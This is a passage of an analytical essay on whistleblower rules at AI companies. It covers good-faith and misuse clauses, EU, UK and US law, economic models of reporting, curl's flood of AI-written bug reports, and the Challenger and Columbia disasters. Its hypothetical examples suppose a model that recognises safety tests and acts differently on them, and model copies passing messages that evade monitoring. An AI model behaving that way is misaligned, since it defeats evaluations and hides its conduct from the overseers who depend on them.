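Hanna would have to connect her suspicion to a breach. The European Union defines breaches as acts or omissions that are unlawful or that defeat the purpose of the rules. It also counts reasonable suspicions as information about breaches, but a breach that has not yet happened must be "very likely to occur". Hanna cannot call a one in three chance very likely. She would have a stronger case if she reported that a breach might already have happened.

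The AI Act may give Hanna a way to do that. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. If researchers already know that models can recognise tests, and her company did nothing to check for it, she could reasonably suspect that its evaluation fell short. But a company can follow good methods and still get a misleading result, so Hanna might be right about the model even though no breach had occurred. She would still be protected if she had reasonable grounds to believe there was one when she reported it.

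#### Penalties for lying and for obtaining evidence

Article 23 of the directive requires member states to provide penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and ways to compensate anyone harmed by it. It does not require penalties for sincere but careless reports. The engineer who misread the server log could therefore lose protection because her belief was unreasonable, without facing a penalty under that article. Her employer might still discipline her under its own rules.

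The EU directive gives reporters more freedom than most company policies in how they get their evidence. They incur no liability for acquiring or accessing the information they report, unless doing so was a criminal offence in its own right. Hanna may therefore be freer in Europe to compare her results with records of real use. She would be unwise to assume that this covers breaking into a database, and she could avoid the question by asking someone with access to make the comparison.

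### Why the United Kingdom dropped good faith

Mrs Street lost her claim because UK law protected most disclosures only if the worker made them in good faith. Parliament removed that condition in the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013. The worker must now reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show a kind of wrongdoing or danger listed in the Employment Rights Act 1996.

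Dame Janet Smith had recommended removing the good-faith condition in 2004, the year the Court of Appeal decided the Street case. She chaired the public inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered many of his patients, and she was concerned that someone who had given a true and important warning could lose their case because of their motive. The government first wanted a public-interest test to stop workers from using whistleblower law in disputes about their own contracts. It then accepted that keeping the good-faith condition as well would give workers two hurdles to clear.

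A worker's motive no longer determines whether her employer acted unlawfully, but it can still affect her compensation. If a tribunal finds that she did not make a disclosure in good faith, it can reduce her compensation by up to 25%. Someone who reported out of spite could therefore lose up to £10,000 of a £40,000 award. Under the old rule, she would have received nothing for whistleblowing.

Hanna's motive would therefore matter little in Britain. She would not need to show a breach of law, because the list includes danger to the health or safety of any individual, with no threshold of 50 people. But a danger that has not yet arisen must be "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) the Employment Appeal Tribunal read that word to mean more probable than not. Hanna's one-in-three probability would be too low. If an earlier version with the same flaw is in use, she might argue that the model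 is already endangering people. She might also argue that the company is failing to meet a legal duty. Otherwise, she would not be protected, even though the law no longer requires good faith.

An engineer would also need to be careful about how she gathers evidence. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher who thought his school's computer system was insecure broke into it to prove it. The school gave him a warning, and he resigned and claimed whistleblower protection. The Court of Appeal found that the school had disciplined him for breaking into the system, not for reporting the weakness.

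### American laws on hazards and false statements

Some American laws already protect workers who warn about hazards that break no rule. The Federal Railroad Safety Act, for example, protects a railway worker who reports a hazardous safety condition in good faith. A conductor who honestly thinks that a coupling is about to fail does not have to identify a regulation that it violates. No federal statute gives AI engineers comparable general protection for warnings about their models.

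New York's general whistleblower law covers what an employee reasonably believes to be a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. LawAI notes that it can apply to significant harm to even one person, which makes it much broader than SB 53. Ganz and Koch recommend the New York approach for AI laws because it doesn't limit how the danger might arise. To use it for credit card fraud, Hanna would have to describe the fraud as a danger to public safety, which would be hard to argue. Biological weapons clearly are such a danger, but she would still have to explain why a suspicion based on forty prompts amounts to a specific one.

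The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when they act together over pay, safety or other working conditions. Employees can lose this protection for a maliciously false statement, meaning one they know is false or make with reckless disregard for the truth, but not for an ordinary mistake. In *Lafayette Park Hotel* (1998), the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that applies the Act, found a hotel's ban on "false, vicious, profane or malicious statements" unlawful. The board has changed its general test for workplace rules more than once since then, so the same wording might be judged differently today.

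"Malicious" has a narrower meaning there than in everyday speech. It doesn't cover an angry engineer who tells the truth, though a company that forbids "malicious intent" may well think it covers her. Hanna would probably get no direct help from labour law anyway, because she is acting alone and is worried about the public, not about conditions at work. She and her colleagues would have a much better case if they complained together that managers were punishing testers for bad results.

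### The federal bill

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues cite the letter in arguing for federal protection. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would address part of this problem by protecting current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be an "AI violation". That term includes violations of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

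The bill has no threshold for deaths or damage, and it covers reports to supervisors as well as to the government. Covering reports to supervisors matters because federal law does not always protect people who report only within their company. AIWI points to the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, which held that the anti-retaliation provision of the Dodd-Frank financial reform law does not protect whistleblowers who have not reported to the SEC.

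Hanna might still have trouble with the words "failure to appropriately respond". When she first tells her manager about the forty pairs, the company has not had a chance to respond. She could argue that it should already have checked for this flaw, but that is a stronger accusation than she wants to make. Her position would improve if managers ignored her first report and she raised the matter again. The bill would protect a second warning more clearly than a first, although the first is the one a company most needs to hear early.

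An engineer worried about theft would have an easier time, because the bill separately covers any lapse in security that "could potentially" allow someone to acquire advanced AI technology. If she found that a departed contractor's password still opened the folder where the company stores a model, she would not have to believe that anyone had used it or was likely to. The sponsors evidently could write a test for an unproven risk, but they did not write one for models that might behave dangerously.

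The bill protects only "lawful" acts, so it would not clearly cover Hanna if she broke the law to obtain customer records. It does not mention motive. It covers information about actual violations, apparently even if the reporter had poor reasons for believing in them. A careless reporter would therefore probably qualify if the report turned out to be right, but not if it turned out to be wrong.

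Commentators sometimes confuse good faith with reasonable belief. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, writes that the bill requires only that whistleblowers act in good faith, but its text requires reasonable belief. Ganz and Koch recommend a "good faith requirement" for internal channels, but refer the reader to a part of their guide that defines reasonable belief. If specialists in these laws treat the terms as interchangeable, an engineer skimming her company's policy probably will too, and she may not notice which standard she has to meet.

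Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced it, tried in late September to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, according to Legal 500. A larger House package, H.R. 8516, also includes support for AI whistleblowers, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. Unless they become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, both bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on frontier AI safety, but considers their scope and timing uncertain under a divided government.

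Until Congress acts, protection for an American engineer depends heavily on the state she works in. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other federal proposals for regulating frontier AI that were under discussion in early December. None of them would override stronger state laws.

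## The case for keeping good-faith and misuse rules

People who want companies to keep good-faith and misuse rules worry first about the people a false report can hurt. They can point out that the main whistleblower laws do not protect knowing lies either.

A company that promises to protect people who report concerns also has a duty to the people they accuse. Suppose someone anonymously tells a company that its launch manager deleted twelve failed safety tests, and the report is untrue. The company might copy his laptop, interview his team and take him off the launch while it investigates. He can't question his accuser. Even after investigators clear him, some of the colleagues they interviewed may suspect that he hid the evidence.

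Anonymity makes this harder to prevent. Someone who invents a story about a colleague normally risks their own reputation if the story is found to be false, and an anonymous channel removes most of that risk. There is good reason to offer anonymity, since honest reporters may fear retaliation, but it protects a liar equally well. Anonymous reports make up 56% of all cases, according to Safecall (2026), a company that sells reporting hotlines.

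Defenders of the rules also point out that investigators have limited time. An investigator who spends a week on a report made out of a grudge has a week less to look into a forged invoice or a skipped safety test. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) says it acts against frivolous claims for whistleblower awards for the same reason, because they use up resources and delay the review of claims that may have merit.

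False reports can also make managers take true ones less seriously. Suppose managers receive 25 serious reports a year and 20 are true. They have good reason to interrupt a launch for any one of them. If people find that they can lie without consequences, and false reports rise from 5 to 20, only half the reports are true. A manager who has already delayed two launches over false reports may be slower to act on the next one. On this argument, Hanna has as much to gain from a misuse clause as anyone, because her evidence is weak and she needs readers who assume that people use the channel honestly. The clause should do her little harm, since she knows of nothing false or misleading in what she has written.

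Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a further worry among AI executives, that companies will become unmanageable or that staff will feel free to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The fear about secrets mostly concerns disclosures outside the company, but the fear about management applies to internal channels too. Researchers at these companies argue about safety almost daily, and anyone who lost an argument could reopen it by filing a report.

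However, a company cannot discipline someone it cannot identify, so a misuse clause mainly affects people who give their names and does least to deter anonymous reporters, who can lie with the least risk. Investigators could try to unmask an anonymous liar, but the same methods would expose honest reporters.

### A model of rewards and penalties

Economists Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) work out part of this argument formally in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*. They examine the common objection that paying whistleblowers encourages false accusations, and ask how governments should set penalties to prevent them.

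The basic model has a firm and one employee. The firm decides whether to break the law. The employee sees what it did and decides whether to accuse it. If he accuses it, a court either convicts or acquits the firm. The employee receives a reward, R, if the court convicts and pays a sanction, f, if it acquits. He cares only about his expected payoff.

The court convicts an innocent firm with probability p and acquits a guilty one with probability q. Buccirossi and colleagues assume that both probabilities are below one half. An employee who knows that the firm is guilty expects to gain (1 − q)R − qf by accusing it, so he does so if (1 − q)/q is greater than f/R. An employee who knows that the firm is innocent expects to gain pR − (1 − p)f, so he falsely accuses it if p/(1 − p) is greater than f/R.

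Because the court is right more than half the time, the first of these odds is always above 1 and the second is always below 1. If the sanction equals the reward, f/R is 1, which is enough to make true accusations worthwhile and false ones unprofitable.

The table applies these formulas to invented numbers. The reward is $100,000, and the court convicts 10% of innocent firms and acquits 30% of guilty ones. The last column adds an employee the basic model leaves out, who thinks there is a one in three chance that the firm is guilty.

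| Sanction if the court acquits | Expected gain if he knows the firm is guilty | Expected gain if he knows it is innocent | Expected gain if he is unsure |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $5,000 | $68,500 | $5,500 | $26,500 |
| $30,000 | $61,000 | −$17,000 | $9,000 |
| $100,000 | $40,000 | −$80,000 | −$40,000 |
| $250,000 | −$5,000 | −$215,000 | −$145,000 |

An employee can expect to profit from a false accusation if the sanction is $5,000. With a $250,000 sanction, even an employee who knows the firm is guilty keeps quiet, because he has a 30% chance of losing a true case. The two middle sanctions encourage true accusations and discourage false ones.

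The sanction also affects whether the firm breaks the law. Suppose the court fines a convicted firm $1 million. If employees accuse only guilty firms, a firm that breaks the law faces a 70% chance of the fine, so it will avoid any scheme worth less than $700,000. If employees accuse the firm whatever it does, it still faces a 10% chance of the fine when it is honest. Honesty then reduces the expected fine by only $600,000, and the firm will go ahead with schemes worth more than that. If nobody reports, the firm will break the law whenever it can profit. False accusations therefore make misconduct more attractive as well as harming innocent people, which is a better argument for sanctions than the nuisance alone.

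#### From fraud to warnings about risk

The model suits the finance clerk well because she knows whether she invented the hotel invoice. If she did, a penalty gives her a reason not to send it.

Hanna is much closer to the employee in the last column. A sanction equal to the reward works for people who know the truth, but it would silence her. A $30,000 sanction would stop the liar and still let her report. So a company that wants to hear from unsure people has reason to use the lightest penalty that deters lying.

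The basic model also penalizes everyone who loses, including honest employees whom the court wrongly disbelieves. A misuse clause aimed only at knowing lies would spare Hanna, provided investigators could tell a lie from a mistake. If they sometimes could not, she would have to weigh that risk before reporting.

A bigger difficulty is that Buccirossi and colleagues treat every report against an innocent firm as a failure. In their ideal outcome, the firm obeys the law and employees accuse only guilty firms. But if Hanna's company runs several thousand more prompts and finds that the model treats tests and customer requests alike, it learns that it can rely on its refusal count. The check may be worth running even though her suspicion was wrong. The threat of her report also would not deter anyone from misconduct, because the launch managers do not know that the test is faulty.

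Companies also don't usually pay people for internal reports, and if R is zero, nobody in the model reports. Real employees do report, so they must have other motives, such as stopping a danger or getting rid of a rival. A penalty can still discourage someone who wants to get rid of a rival. But an engineer who gains nothing personally from being right may need very little discouragement to leave the matter to others.

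Buccirossi and colleagues extend the model to include retaliation, which the employee suffers whether or not the court believes him. In the example above, retaliation that cost him $75,000 would keep him quiet even if he faced no sanction and knew the firm was guilty, because his expected reward is only $70,000. They also find that greater accuracy is the only change with unambiguously good effects, since it helps truthful accusers and exposes liars. A company that worries about false reports might therefore do better to hire a more capable investigator than to write a harsher clause. They advise governments against making whistleblowers report internally first, because guilty managers could use the channel to buy an employee's silence.

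### Tips to the SEC

The SEC's award programme is a good place to look for false and frivolous reports because it offers large sums of money. Whistleblowers whose information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year.

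It also received about 27,000 tips, of which two people sent about 12,000, or 44%. The year before, the same two had sent more than 14,000, which was more than half of the total of about 24,980 reported by Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Tips from everyone else rose from fewer than 11,000 to about 15,000, a larger increase than the totals show.

A defender of misuse rules can reasonably take this as proof that a very small number of people can fill a channel. It is weaker evidence that many people lie, because the SEC does not say that the bulk tips were false. Two people who send thousands of tips each are also fairly easy to recognise, so threatening all the other senders would be a clumsy way to deal with them.

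The SEC's rule against frivolous submissions is narrow. The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more award claims that it finds frivolous or without any plausible connection between the person's tip and the case. The rule applies to award claims, so someone who sends a mistaken tip and never claims an award does not risk a bar. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC barred five claimants and issued final orders denying awards to 275 people, so it can deny many claims without treating the claimants as abusers. It can also reduce an award if a whistleblower undermined their employer's internal reporting system, but it reduced none for that reason in 2025.

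In VoxEU, Buccirossi and colleagues conclude from American experience that false reports have not been a major problem for reward programmes. They rely partly on the agencies that run the programmes, which have an interest in calling them successful. Whistleblowers also submit SEC tips under penalty of perjury, a deterrent that most company channels lack. Buccirossi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who thinks outright fabrication is unlikely under those conditions but expects a large bounty to lead some people to see honest conduct as suspicious. Those people would believe what they reported, so a rule against lying would do little to stop them.

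### The flood of reports to curl

The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have had a much worse time. From April 2019 they ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders who found security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, gives the history in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. In the first five and a half years, people sent 477 reports, and the team confirmed 73 of them, or about 15%, as security vulnerabilities. Another 92 identified ordinary bugs, and 311 identified nothing wrong.

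The share of confirmed vulnerabilities fell below 5% in 2025 as people began submitting reports written by AI tools. Stenberg estimated that summer that about a fifth of submissions were "AI slop", meaning machine-written reports that no one had properly checked. Three or four members of the seven-person curl team looked at each report, for half an hour to three hours each. At that rate, if one report in twenty was sound, the team would need 30 to 240 person-hours to find one real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

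Long, well-written reports about flaws that did not exist took the team far more work than obvious rubbish, which it could dismiss in minutes. That should worry an AI company, because its employees can easily produce a plausible ten-page report about a model from a few odd outputs.

The team banned and publicly ridiculed people who submitted slop, and its reporting platform lowered their reputation scores. Stenberg called bans "rather toothless" because a new user could open another account the following week. He also rejected a fee for submitting reports, partly because it would discourage some people with real findings. The team stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In its notice, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the team blamed the bounty for giving people too strong an incentive to make up problems in bad faith.

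By April the slop had stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), Stenberg writes that the confirmed share of reports had returned to about 15% or 16%, though nearly every report still involved AI. When someone asked what the team had changed, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The improvement apparently came from better AI tools that had begun to find real flaws, rather than from the end of the payments.

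This did not keep the team from being overloaded, because people were now sending reports at about twice the 2025 rate. In June the team announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with support contracts. If an emergency arose, Stenberg wrote in *curl summer of bliss* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), "we get to read about it in August". He later called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the reports had left no room for other work (*What the bliss taught us*, daniel.haxx.se, 2026).

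On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward. If the report had arrived through the ordinary channel in early July, it would have waited about a month. The maintainers were still struggling in the autumn, and from 26 October they required people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where others could help assess them, as daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains.

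Curl's experience supports the claim that a channel can fail when it receives more reports than its staff can read. But by the time the team closed the channel, most of the slop had gone and the reports were much better. A misuse clause can reduce lies, and perhaps careless reports, but it does nothing about a large number of honest ones. To handle those, a company would need more reviewers or a better way to sort reports.

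Hanna also differs from the people who swamped curl with reports. They were mostly strangers with a chance of payment and little to lose from a ban. She has a job, a manager and colleagues, and she cannot return under another name, so a penalty too weak to deter them could be more than enough to deter her.

### Reports that investigators cannot confirm

Company hotlines receive far fewer reports. The median company received a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, according to NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026). At that rate, a company with 4,000 employees would receive about 66 reports a year, covering everything from harassment to theft.

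Investigators substantiated 45% to 48% of reports in every region NAVEX (2025) studied, and NAVEX's 2026 summary notes a slight fall. NAVEX sells hotlines and case-management software, so it benefits when companies believe that reports are worth having. ASIC (2025), the Australian companies regulator, sells no such products and found large differences in substantiation rates between companies, so an average reveals little about any one channel.

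Some reports in the other half may still be true. Suppose 60 out of 100 reports are true, and investigators confirm three out of every four true ones. They will substantiate 45, which matches the bottom of NAVEX's range. Of the 55 they do not substantiate, 15 are true. Investigators may have been unable to confirm these because a witness had left the company or an anonymous reporter never answered a follow-up question. The other 40 are wrong, but a substantiation rate does not show how many of those reporters lied and how many misread a log or repeated something they had heard. Reliable estimates of malicious reports are hard to find, so defenders of misuse clauses lack a good measure of the problem they want to solve.

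A report can also be useful even if it fails the investigators' test. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl turned out to be "just a bug", according to daniel.haxx.se. None of these was a confirmed vulnerability, but each identified something to fix. Similarly, an investigator might conclude that nobody at Hanna's company broke a rule, but her forty pairs of prompts could still lead the team to design a better test.

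A healthy channel may have a low substantiation rate for speculative concerns. If thirty engineers each report a risk that they correctly judge to have a one in three chance of being real, about twenty of those risks will turn out not to be real. The engineers who reported them have not abused the channel, and a company that disciplined people for such reports would mostly punish good judgement.

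Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), guidance from an American law firm that advises employers, also tells companies to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because one legitimate concern in an otherwise baseless complaint can create legal risk if the company doesn't investigate it properly. The advice is meant to protect the company, but it conflicts with a policy of discouraging such complaints.

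### Companies that receive more reports

If most extra reports were noise, companies with busier channels might benefit little from them. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The data came from NAVEX's hotlines and covered some 15 years, according to JD Supra. Stubben and Welch counted a company as a more active user of its system if, among other things, its employees sent more reports and included more information in them. They then compared this activity with the company's later record.

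According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies that received more reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts involved were smaller. In an earlier account of the work, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) argue that a large number of reports about theft, harassment or financial manipulation may mean that managers hear about these problems early enough to act, and not necessarily that the company has more of them.

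The study cannot establish that the reports caused the better results. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also typically older and more profitable, and a well-run company might both encourage employees to speak up and give people fewer reasons to sue. Statistical controls can account for measurable differences such as profits, but managers' decency and competence are much harder to measure. All the companies used the same vendor, so the results may not apply to companies with a mailbox and a part-time compliance officer, or with no channel at all.

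The study also does not separate strict rules from loose ones. Some of the busiest channels may have had firm misuse clauses, and a defender could argue that these clauses were part of the reason employees and managers trusted the channels. Researchers would need an experiment or a rule change to isolate the effect of the wording. Most of the reports concerned misconduct, so they provide little evidence about how a company would fare if it received more warnings like Hanna's.

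The results do undermine the habit of treating a low number of reports as a sign of success. Stubben and Welch write in an article on the vendor NAVEX's site that many executive teams told compliance officers their goal was to receive no reports. A severe misuse clause would help a company reach that goal, and the number of reports would fall whether the clause stopped people from lying or from telling the truth.

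## The case that the rules silence engineers who are unsure

People who want companies to loosen their good-faith and misuse rules usually accept that a liar deserves no protection. They object that the rules also frighten honest people, especially those with the weakest evidence. Unlike a liar, Hanna, with her forty pairs of prompts, can't be sure whether she is breaking the rules.

### Why an honest engineer might say nothing

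Hanna knows that her company protects people who report in good faith, but she doesn't know how a reviewer would judge whether she had. The reviewer could object that she gave her concern only a one-in-three chance of being right, or could question her motive. She is also unlikely to know how the company decided earlier cases.

The company would make that judgement, at least at first. A court might overrule it, but by then Hanna could have lost her job and spent a year paying a lawyer. The company also wants to release the model she is questioning. Its reviewers may be fair, but she has to decide whether to report before she can find out.

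By her own estimate, Hanna has a two in three chance of being wrong and having delayed a launch for nothing, whereas the finance clerk with the forged invoice can expect an investigation to support her. How mistaken reports are treated therefore matters much more to Hanna than to the clerk.

Nobody will punish Hanna for keeping quiet. A company could require staff to report every safety worry, but it could hardly discipline an engineer for a suspicion she never wrote down. If the model later causes harm, Hanna may feel terrible, but people will question the managers who approved it, and she will still have her job.

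A company can therefore lose her report without ever having punished an honest engineer. She only has to think that it might.

### A model of her decision

A simple model shows how small that fear can be and still matter. Let p be the probability Hanna gives to her concern, a the chance that the company acts on a true report, and B the value she places on a true report that leads to action. If she is wrong, q is the chance that the company treats her report as misuse, and L is what that would cost her. Reporting also takes effort, c, whether or not she is right. She reports if

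p·a·B > (1 − p)·q·L + c

The left side is what she expects to gain, and the right side is what she expects to lose. Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which she will report:

p > (q·L + c) / (a·B + q·L)

Suppose the company acts on half of all true reports. Hanna values a true report that leads to action at 100 points, being treated as an abuser of the channel at −200, and the effort of writing the report at −2. Her colleague Omar, also invented, assigns the same values, but his concern is much less likely to be true. He thinks there is a 5% chance that the company's monitoring software misses messages that copies of the model pass to one another.

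| Chance that a wrong report counts as misuse (q) | Lowest probability worth reporting | Hanna, at 33% | Omar, at 5% |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | Reports | Reports |
| 1% | 8% | Reports | Stays silent |
| 5% | 20% | Reports | Stays silent |
| 20% | 47% | Stays silent | Stays silent |

Hanna stops reporting once she thinks the company would treat about 11% of mistaken reports as misuse (q). Omar stops at about 0.25%, so he will stay silent if he thinks the company would treat even one mistaken report in 300 that way.

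The company should want to hear from him. Suppose it would lose 1,000 points from the harm he has in mind, a review would use 5 points, and the company still acts on only half of the true reports. Reviewing his concern then prevents an expected loss of 25 points, five times what the review uses. On these numbers, any concern with a probability above 1% is worth a review. But if engineers put q at 5%, they will report only concerns with a probability above 20%.

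The penalty can be large for engineers at AI companies. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Engineers who lose their jobs may lose any equity that has not vested. Foreign engineers may also lose the right to stay in the country, which makes it harder to fight a dismissal in court. If these losses raised L from 200 to 600, with q at 5%, the lowest probability worth reporting would rise from 20% to 40%, and Hanna would stay silent.

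#### What the numbers leave out

The numbers are invented, so the model can't be used to predict how many engineers stay silent. Its results depend a good deal on B, the value an engineer places on a true report that leads to action. An engineer who joined the company because she fears a catastrophe might set B at 1,000 points. With q at 5%, she would report any concern she thought more than about 2% likely to be true. Safety teams may well attract people like this, in which case the rules would deter fewer team members than the table suggests.

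On the other hand, the model assumes that the company never treats a true report as misuse, though in practice it might if investigators could not confirm the report. If the company is equally likely to treat a true report as misuse when it does not act on it, the threshold at a q of 20% rises from 47% to 60%. The model also leaves out retaliation against people whose reports investigators have confirmed.

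In the model, a check that finds nothing wrong has no value, and Hanna can only report or stay silent. In practice she could mention her results over lunch or ask Omar to run another hundred prompts. This may be less risky than a formal report, and if concerns raised this way reliably reach the people in charge, a frightening clause in the channel's rules will do less damage.

A defender of misuse rules could also object that the chance of action is not fixed. If a clause keeps out liars, managers may take the remaining reports more seriously. Suppose a clause raises q from zero to 1% but also raises the chance of action from 50% to 60%. Hanna is better off because her expected gain rises by more than her expected loss. Omar still stays silent. The chance of action would have to rise to 98% to keep the threshold at 4%. A misuse clause can therefore help people whose concerns are fairly likely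 to be correct while deterring people whose concerns are unlikely to be.

The calculation for the company assumes that it has enough reviewers. If twenty engineers each report a separate concern that has a 5% chance of being right, about one will be right. The company loses 100 points by reviewing all twenty and prevents an expected loss of 500, so it still gains, but its reviewers will spend most of their time on reports that come to nothing. Reports like that quickly exhausted curl's small team of maintainers.

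### Beliefs that people bring to work

Few engineers would do this arithmetic before deciding whether to write to a safety mailbox. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In the first of four studies, they interviewed people at a large corporation and found that such beliefs lay behind a reluctance to speak up, even with suggestions meant to help the company. They then used surveys to see whether the beliefs were more widespread.

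They identified five beliefs. People may think that a manager will take criticism of a project personally, that they should not embarrass the boss in front of others, that they should not go over the boss's head, or that speaking up will damage their careers. They may also think that they need solid data or a solution before speaking up, which Leaderonomics' *Self-Censorship* describes as a feeling that one should not present an under-developed argument.

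*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary by From the pages, reports that the five beliefs were common and helped to explain silence at work beyond what other factors could explain. That result does not by itself mean the effect was large. Surveys also have trouble separating cause from effect, since someone who kept quiet may decide afterwards that she lacked the data.

If Hanna holds the belief about solid data, she may never check whether her company requires evidence, because she already assumes that any sensible company would. A request for names, dates and a specific violation, like the one in Anthropic's rules, would then seem to confirm her assumption, even if the company meant only to help its investigators.

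Hanna may not experience her reluctance as fear, either. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's remark that people sometimes experience their unwillingness to speak as "a sense of inappropriateness". Hanna might say in a survey that she is not afraid of retaliation and still feel that it would be unprofessional to trouble a safety committee with forty prompts. A company that asked its staff only about fear would not learn that she was reluctant to report.

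This evidence gives only limited support to the case for looser rules. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes the beliefs as ones that employees absorb from dealing with authority over time. Hanna may therefore have formed hers at school or in an earlier job, in which case deleting a misuse clause would not remove it. She might need someone to tell her plainly that unfinished evidence is welcome. Detert and Edmondson also studied speaking up at work in general, which includes much more than formal safety reports.

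### The night before Challenger

Two NASA disasters show what can happen when the demand for solid data comes from managers and not just from unspoken beliefs. Neither involved a misuse clause, so they are evidence about demands for proof, not about threats of discipline.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. Before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned about the joints in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center. He wrote of his "honest and very real fear" that without immediate action they could lose a flight.

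The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard testimony about a teleconference between Thiokol and NASA the evening before the launch. Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight Boisjoly had found black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. He argued that cold rubber would harden and seal too slowly. Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that much more gas had got past on the cold flight, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back.

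Thiokol first recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching.

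Lund later told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that on that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of the joints held the next morning, so a claim that the cold would make them all fail would have been false. Boisjoly was right about the danger because the cold made a failure more likely, but no amount of data could have shown that a failure was certain.

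Challenger is an awkward example of silence, however, because the engineers spoke up. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Hardy testified that nobody on the call had been prevented from making a point. The demand for proof mainly gave managers a reason to overrule the engineers, which they could do without doubting Boisjoly's honesty. A policy that fully protected him from discipline would not have changed the decision.

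When Thiokol returned to the line with its new recommendation, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. The officials in charge of the launch never heard about the argument. The launch director later said that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit, so an unproven warning could have stopped the launch if it had reached him.

### The pictures nobody took of Columbia

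The Columbia disaster is closer to Hanna's situation because the engineers wanted someone to look before deciding what to do. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. A team from NASA and its contractors tried to estimate the damage. Their software was designed for far smaller debris, so they thought they needed pictures of the wing, which the military might have been able to take.

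The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes what happened to their request. Linda Ham, who led the team managing the mission, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None said yes, and she did not ask the engineers who were analysing the damage. NASA had already asked the military to prepare to photograph the shuttle, but it withdrew that request within 90 minutes. A manager at a contractor told the engineers' co-leader that NASA would seek pictures only if they had a "mandatory need".

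Most of the engineers could not explain to the investigators what a "mandatory need" was. They wanted pictures because they didn't know how bad the damage was, but to get them they had to show the damage was bad enough to justify looking. Hanna would be in the same position if her company demanded solid evidence before running more tests.

Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who led the team with her, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He warned that the damage could present grave hazards, and cited the safety posters around NASA that told people to say so if something was not safe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command, a reason close to one of the beliefs that Detert and Edmondson identified. The next day, a colleague offered to pursue the pictures through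 another part of NASA. Rocha declined because he thought managers were unlikely to change their minds without definitive data.

Other members of the team told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that their peers and managers might have ridiculed them for raising contrary views. They did not mention a rule or a formal penalty. In the reporting model, ridicule would count as part of L, and repealing a company's misuse clause would not remove that part.

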